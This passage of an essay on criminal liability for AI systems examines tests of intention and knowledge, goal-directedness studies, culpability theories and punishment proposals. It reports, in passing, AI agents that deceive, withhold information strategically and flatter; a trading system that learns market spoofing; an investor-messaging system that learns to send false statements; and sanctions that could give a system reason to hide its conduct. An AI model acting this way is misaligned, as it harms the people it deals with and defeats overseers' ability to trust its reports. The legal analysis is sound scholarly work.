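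This account works best for software with separate, labelled stores of beliefs and plans. A large neural network has no such labels, and Lagioia and Sartor acknowledge that its internal configuration at the time of the act may be impossible to recover. They suggest that courts could presume that a system intended the highly likely results of an act if it acted with full awareness and could have anticipated them. But this would treat many cases of knowledge as intention. The car on the pavement would count as intending the collision, even though it would not have followed the pedestrian.

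### Ashton's definitions

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, tries to define intent in a way that does not depend on how a system works inside. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternative actions, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed to bring it about. The result does not have to be likely. For example, an assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to kill.

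The aim can be explicit or implicit. It is implicit if the agent could have chosen another action that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that this reflects how courts infer intention from conduct, but the definition seems too broad. A careful car with a 0.01% chance of hitting someone could have stayed in the garage, where the chance was zero, so it would count as intending any collision it foresaw as possible. Ashton notes that a car trying to minimise such risks might never leave the garage, but treats this as a control problem rather than an objection to the definition. Abbott and Sarch's test avoids the problem because it depends on whether the car adjusts its behaviour to make a collision more likely.

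Ashton is more convincing on side effects. Suppose someone puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and it has, say, a 30% chance of exploding. The bomb will probably fail, so the passengers' deaths are not practically certain, but they are if the plan succeeds. Ashton counts this as oblique intent, the English counterpart of knowledge. Abbott and Sarch's test for knowledge does not assume that the plan succeeds, so a system could escape a finding of knowledge merely because its plan was likely to fail.

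Ashton's definitions rely on the agent's own estimates, and some algorithms do not make any. Systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning, for example, can learn which actions bring rewards without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause. A court would then have to infer foresight from behaviour, as it does with people.

### Measuring intention and goals

Some legal scholars doubt that AI systems have any intentions to infer. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) concludes that generative AI models lack the mental states, dispositions or attitudes that constitute intentions. Abbott and Sarch's proposal does not depend on the models having mental states, because it asks the law only to treat certain patterns of behaviour as intention. It would fail if the models lacked the dispositions, but researchers can test for those.

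*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for judging afterwards whether an agent acted intentionally. It calculates an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency from a record of what the agent did. If the agency is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method reaches no conclusion and generates similar scenarios to gather more evidence. This fits a criminal trial fairly well, since the prosecution should lose if the evidence is unclear. But choosing the thresholds is partly a legal decision about how much doubt is acceptable.

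Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal. They gave eight models tasks such as building the highest possible two-block tower after taking imprecise measurements of the blocks. They also tested the necessary skills separately and used the results to estimate how well each model would do if it used those skills fully. They then scored its actual performance on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (full use). In an invented example, random choice gives a 14 cm tower, full use of the model's skills gives 18 cm and the model builds one of 17 cm, so it scores (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75.

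Most of the models scored below 1. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The legal difficulty applies beyond these models, because a low score does not show a lack of intention. A burglar who tries only half-heartedly to open a safe, for example, still intends to open it.

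In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through grids towards a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. As with the car and the shadows, a system can be drawn towards something that its instructions gave it no reason to pursue.

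They then trained separate classifiers to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the task. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. A court would want this kind of evidence, because intention and knowledge depend on how the defendant saw the situation. It could help to distinguish a car that aimed at a pedestrian from one that mistook the pedestrian for a shadow. However, the reconstructed maps were only about 70–75% accurate, and simple interventions on the model's internal states did not reliably change its behaviour, so the experiment did not establish that those states caused the moves.

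Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader score based on legal and philosophical criteria for intent. Evaluators would rate a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, each from 0 to 4, and average the ratings. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. They have not yet tested the method empirically, and they want to use it to decide how much human oversight a system needs rather than whether to convict it.

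The score would be a poor test of mens rea. A system with no foresight and top marks for everything else would score 3.2, higher than the contract assistant, even though knowledge and recklessness require foresight. The score also describes a system's general tendencies, whereas a court has to decide what the defendant intended or knew about a particular result at the time of the act.

### Asking the system what it knew

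Abbott and Sarch treat it as a sign of knowledge that a system would answer yes if asked whether a fact was practically certain. A shopping program in 2019 might have had no way to answer. A language model almost always answers, but its answer may be unreliable. Lagioia and Sartor warned that designers could build systems that lie about their internal states, or that lie when the truth would hinder their goals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that AI agents can already deceive people, strategically withhold information and behave sycophantically.

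Suppose a language model had been running the Harvard shopper, and an investigator later asks it whether it knew the material was dangerous. The model might say yes only because the question suggests that answer, or it might falsely say no. Even an honest and accurate yes could reflect what the model can work out when asked, rather than what it considered when it placed the order. People can also lie or reconstruct their memories, but jurors have long experience of judging other people and very little of judging language models.

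Abbott and Sarch require several dispositions together, not answers alone. The others are harder to fake after the event because they leave traces in what the system did. If the shopper's records showed that it had asked the seller for lead shielding, that would be better evidence that it knew the material was radioactive than anything it told an investigator.

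## Whether an AI system can be culpable, and the other retributivist objections

A court could find that an AI system acted with a guilty mind and still have no grounds for blaming it, just as the law excuses a small child who takes a toy on purpose. According to the broad Eligibility Challenge, if an AI system cannot deliberate, it has no capacity for culpability, and convicting it would not serve the law's purpose of condemning culpable wrongdoing. Abbott and Sarch answer this objection and three others: that a human is always the one to blame, that the punishment would fall on innocent owners, and that nothing a court does to a machine counts as punishment.

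### Culpability as insufficient regard

Abbott and Sarch adopt a theory on which people are criminally culpable to the extent that their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. A driver who speeds through a crowded street to catch a train gives too little weight to the pedestrians' safety. If the driver slows down only for fear of a fine, he has done all that the law requires, even if he doesn't care about the pedestrians. Abbott and Sarch think the law has good reason not to require more, because rules about private motives would be unclear and intrusive.

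Companies can be culpable in this sense. Suppose a manufacturer learns through its employees that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water. The law recognises this as a reason to change the process. If the company carries on as before, it has given that reason too little weight in its decision-making, which Abbott and Sarch call "paradigmatic criminal culpability". They apply the same test to an AI system that can take account of human interests and legal requirements. If its behaviour is inconsistent with taking proper account of them, the law could deem it culpable.

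The test excludes many harmful systems. If a delivery drone can recognise playgrounds and has instructions not to fly low over them, but does so to save a minute, it may be culpable. If its camera mistakes the playground for an empty car park, the fault lies in its information, not in how it weighed the children's safety. The Harvard Automated Shopper, which bought radioactive material for students, probably fails the test too, because nothing in the example suggests that it could consider anyone's safety. Oddly, a developer who gives a system no way to consider safety makes it less eligible for punishment, although the developer may then be negligent.

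Abbott and Sarch describe insufficient regard as a form of ill will or indifference. A person's conduct can be evidence of such an attitude, but Abbott and Sarch assume that AI has no experiences, so it is unclear what attitude a machine's conduct could reveal. They reply that a functional equivalent is enough for legal culpability, as opposed to moral responsibility. This reply works if culpability consists in the pattern of conduct itself. If conduct matters only as evidence of an attitude, the law would be relying on another fiction and would need a reason to adopt it.

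### Whether companies are a good model

The polluting company can weigh reasons because its employees can. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that this makes companies a poor model for AI. A company consists of human agents and acts only through them, and neither is true of an AI system. They imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages. The software would go on discriminating even if the programmer gave up racism, whereas a racist organisation would change if all its members did.

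Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies themselves are morally responsible. They argue that if employees are to blame for what a company did, the company had no choice, much like a person whose brain a neuroscientist controls. If no employee is to blame, the company may not be either. In their example, a mafia boss plans to kill a rival, but the boss's toddler mistakes a real gun for a toy and shoots the rival first. The boss intended to kill, but that intention did not cause the death, so the boss is not responsible for murder.

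Bhargava and Velasquez weaken the argument by analogy. The polluting company shows that an organisation can weigh reasons when the people in it do, so a system with no people in it needs a separate argument. This does not show that AI cannot be responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez leave that question open and suggest that a direct argument for AI responsibility may be easier to make, since an autonomous system cannot be excused on the ground that its members made it act.

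Abbott and Sarch could reply that Bhargava and Velasquez are discussing moral responsibility and concede that the law may treat any kind of entity as if it were responsible. But the precedents for this include pigs, rats and snails, so the concession does little to help Abbott and Sarch. Legal culpability has to require more than a snail is capable of. Abbott and Sarch's test does, because it requires the capacity to take account of human interests, which snails lack and some AI systems perhaps have.

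### Intention without culpability

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) accept that some AI systems can act intentionally but deny that they can be culpable. Their main example is a trading system whose only goal is profit. It learns to place large orders that it intends to cancel before anyone fills them, a form of market manipulation called spoofing. The system intends the manipulation as a means to profit. But criminal responsibility also requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons, and this system responds only to self-interested ones. They point out that infants are in a similar position.

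Nerantzi and Sartor focus on a system that considers only its user's interests, whereas Abbott and Sarch discuss one that can also consider other people's. Nerantzi and Sartor agree that engineers could build a system that follows legal or moral rules, but they think it would still lack the capacity for responsibility. The main disagreement is over whether legal culpability requires understanding why other people's interests matter, or only being able to give those interests weight. The law's treatment of people offers some support for the less demanding view. Courts generally convict psychopaths who knew what they were doing and that it was illegal, even though their grasp of moral reasons may be poor.

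Nerantzi and Sartor would leave culpability aside and deter such systems through a separate regime outside criminal law. In their worked example, manipulation earns the system 10 units if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages its reputation. Honest trading earns 2, and the chance of detection is 20%.

- With no sanction, manipulation is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 8) = 9.6 on average, so the system manipulates the market.
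- With a sanction of 100, it is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −92) = −10.4, so the system trades honestly.

The sanction has to be much larger than the gain because detection is unlikely. A sanction of 10 would leave manipulation worth 7.6, still far more than honest trading, and on these figures only a sanction above 38 would deter it. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, even 100 would be too little, so the regime would give the system a reason to hide what it does.

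The sanction must also bear on the system's goals. In this model it does, because those goals track the user's finances, so the proposal is much like fining the user. It would also be hard to apply to current agents built on language models, which generally have no explicit table of costs and benefits to which a legislature could add a penalty.

### Whether a human is always to blame

A sceptic might say that we never need to convict an AI system, because whenever one seems culpable, some developer, owner or user is really the culpable one. Critics of corporate punishment argue similarly. After an oil spill, they look for the inspector who skipped a check or the manager who pressed staff to save money.

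Abbott and Sarch reply that the law could always find such a person only by criminalising tiny failings, such as a moment's inattention or too little resistance to groupthink. Whenever an AI system caused harm, investigators would have to search the developer's internal affairs for the slightest mistake. This would threaten people's autonomy and freedom of expression, and the authorities could easily abuse it. A well-designed criminal law will therefore leave some harms for which no individual is guilty. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this a "responsibility deficit". It can arise, for example, when a group's members are blamelessly ignorant of what their contributions will lead to.

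Bhargava and Velasquez consider the idea confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. Abbott and Sarch raise a similar doubt in a footnote, suggesting that there may be less blame to assign if the individuals have an excuse. This limits what their reply can achieve. If five engineers each make a trivial mistake, there may be good reason not to prosecute any of them, but evidence that the AI system did wrong has to come from its own conduct, not from their mistakes.

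An AI system's conduct can be a Hard AI Crime, a case in which no identifiable person is criminally at fault, even when it is known who built or used the system. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products are more likely to win investors over, and it sends them without any human checking. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly can be a crime. The company is known, but none of its employees knew about the statements. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which the Law Commission thinks may be difficult.

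Showing that someone was at fault may be easier than that suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the Law Commission tells lawyers to check every case that a language model cites, because it is well known that these systems invent things. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a company that let a language model write to investors unsupervised. The company might answer that it had tested the system thoroughly and had no reason to expect lies. If that were true, and nobody else was at fault, this would be a Hard AI Crime even though the developer and user were known. Fault in a real incident would likewise depend on what the people involved had tested, what warnings they had received and how closely they supervised the system.

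This example also suits Abbott and Sarch's argument better than their own example does. The Harvard shopper did not aim at anyone's death, but the investor system uses false statements to persuade, so a court could more plausibly find that it had the required mental state. Even so, the Law Commission does not assume that every gap in liability needs filling, since there are already many harms for which nobody is legally liable.

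### Harm to innocent owners

When a court fines a company, shareholders who did nothing wrong lose money, just as an owner loses an AI system that a court orders destroyed. Christina Mulligan, a law professor who has defended punishing robots for the sake of their victims, worries that destroying a robot could be disproportionate if it is unique or very expensive compared with the harm it did.

The objection appeals to the desert constraint, which forbids punishing people beyond what their culpability deserves. For example, it would be wrong to execute a jaywalker even if doing so saved lives by deterring others. One Kantian justification for the constraint is that the execution would use the jaywalker merely as a means. One could reply that the owner's loss is not punishment, because the court does not impose it for any offence by the owner. Abbott and Sarch find this unsatisfying, since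 the state also has strong reasons not to knowingly harm bystanders. They put more weight on the fact that most punishment harms innocent people, including the children of prisoners.

They also suggest ways to reduce the harm. For corporations, the legal scholar Will Thomas proposes paying a company's fine out of the bonuses of managers who contributed to the crime. For AI, a court could order reprogramming instead of destruction, or the law could require that a fund to cover criminal liability be in place before anyone operates the system.

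Bhargava and Velasquez think the problem does not arise for AI, because an AI system is not a group of people. But punishing an AI system can still harm its owner and others who are not part of it. If a court shut down a hospital's diagnostic software, the hospital would lose money and patients might wait longer for treatment.

A more serious difficulty is that the main benefit Abbott and Sarch claim for punishing AI, deterring developers, owners and users, depends on this kind of harm. In a Hard AI Crime, these people have done nothing criminal, yet their loss is what deters others. Gentler penalties would be fairer to them but deter less. John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, similarly objects to punishing companies because collective punishment, though it may well work, is unjust.

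### Whether anything is unpleasant for a machine

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment by five conditions:

1. It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority imposing it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

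A court sentencing an AI system could meet the last four conditions, but the first, that punishment be unpleasant, is a problem if nothing is unpleasant to a machine. Bhargava and Velasquez say that infecting a self-driving car with a virus after a fatal crash would be like shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They add that when a court punishes a company, at least somebody suffers.

Abbott and Sarch point to the word "normally". The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted and imprisoned to further his political aims, but his imprisonment was still punishment. They suggest that people normally consider being shut down unpleasant too. However, Breivik was an exception, since human beings normally find prison unpleasant. Software is routinely shut down, and no software finds it unpleasant.

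Abbott and Sarch ask whether a machine can have interests that punishment sets back, even if it feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that living things can do well or badly by the standards of their own form of life. Drought is bad for an oak, although the oak does not suffer. An AI system also has functions, so destroying it might be bad for it in a similar way. The philosopher Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests of their own, because he thought interests come from desires and aims, which require something like belief or awareness. Abbott and Sarch do not choose between these views, and they offer the function-based view only as one possible defence of AI punishment.

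This defence is weak for two reasons. First, Foot describes the good of plants and animals as independent of what other species need or want, whereas a shopping program has its function because people wanted something to do their shopping. Second, the function-based view does not fit the remedy that Abbott and Sarch prefer. Reprogramming a delivery robot to stop hitting pedestrians makes it a better delivery robot, so on this view the robot benefits. Destruction fits the view better, but it does the most harm to innocent owners.

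As a fallback, Sarch and Abbott separate conviction from punishment. A court might convict an AI system for breaking a prohibition in a way that showed insufficient regard, but impose no punishment on it. If people had voluntarily accepted responsibility for operating the system safely, they could bear the sentence, much as a company's members bear its fine.

A conviction of this kind would still condemn the harm publicly, which might comfort the victims. Mulligan argues that victims of robots may need revenge against them to be psychologically satisfied. This is a prediction about how people would react, but the research that Abbott and Sarch cite in support is about the human tendency to attribute minds to companies and robots. People might see a robot as blameworthy and still feel cheated when a court convicts it and nobody else.

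### What would change if AI had feelings

Evidence that AI systems could suffer would answer the objection that nothing is unpleasant to them, but it would undermine several of Abbott and Sarch's other replies. In particular, they could no longer assume that the desert constraint does not protect AI. A strict liability offence, or a rule that treated a developer's recklessness as the system's own, would expose the system to suffering it did not deserve. Destroying a blameless system to frighten other developers would use it merely as a means.

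Even setting feelings aside, two of Abbott and Sarch's claims are in some tension. They first say that AI has no interests, so punishing it cannot be unfair to it, but later suggest that it may have function-based interests, so punishing it makes sense. They can hold both positions only if these interests are enough to make punishment possible but too slight to give the system a claim to fairness. That may be right about fairness, since people do not think cutting down an oak is unjust to the oak, but few people would call it a punishment either.

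### Why Abbott and Sarch still reject punishment

Even if all these replies succeed, Abbott and Sarch think the alternatives to punishment are better. Proving an AI system's mental state could require expert evidence so technical that trials would become prohibitively expensive. The system would also need legal personality. This could be limited to obligations, but Abbott and Sarch fear "rights creep", in which rights accumulate over time, as they have for American companies, whose political spending now has constitutional protection. After the European Parliament asked in 2017 for a legal status for robots to be considered, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. The Law Commission notes that nobody can currently sue or prosecute an AI system because it has no legal personality. It describes granting this status as a "potentially radical" option that current systems may not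 be advanced enough to warrant, and makes no proposal for reform.

Abbott and Sarch would instead make a designated human or company, the Responsible Person, answerable for each system. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise usually the owner. The law would impose duties of supervision and care, and a negligent or reckless breach would be a crime. This would provide much of the public condemnation that convicting the AI system could offer, but not in every case. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about strict criminal liability for people, so a Responsible Person who had taken reasonable care would normally be innocent. In a case like the Harvard shopper's, there might still be nobody to convict, and the students' families would have to rely on civil liability or a compensation fund. Abbott and Sarch suggest financing such a fund through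 a tax on AI, modelled on the American scheme for people injured by vaccines.
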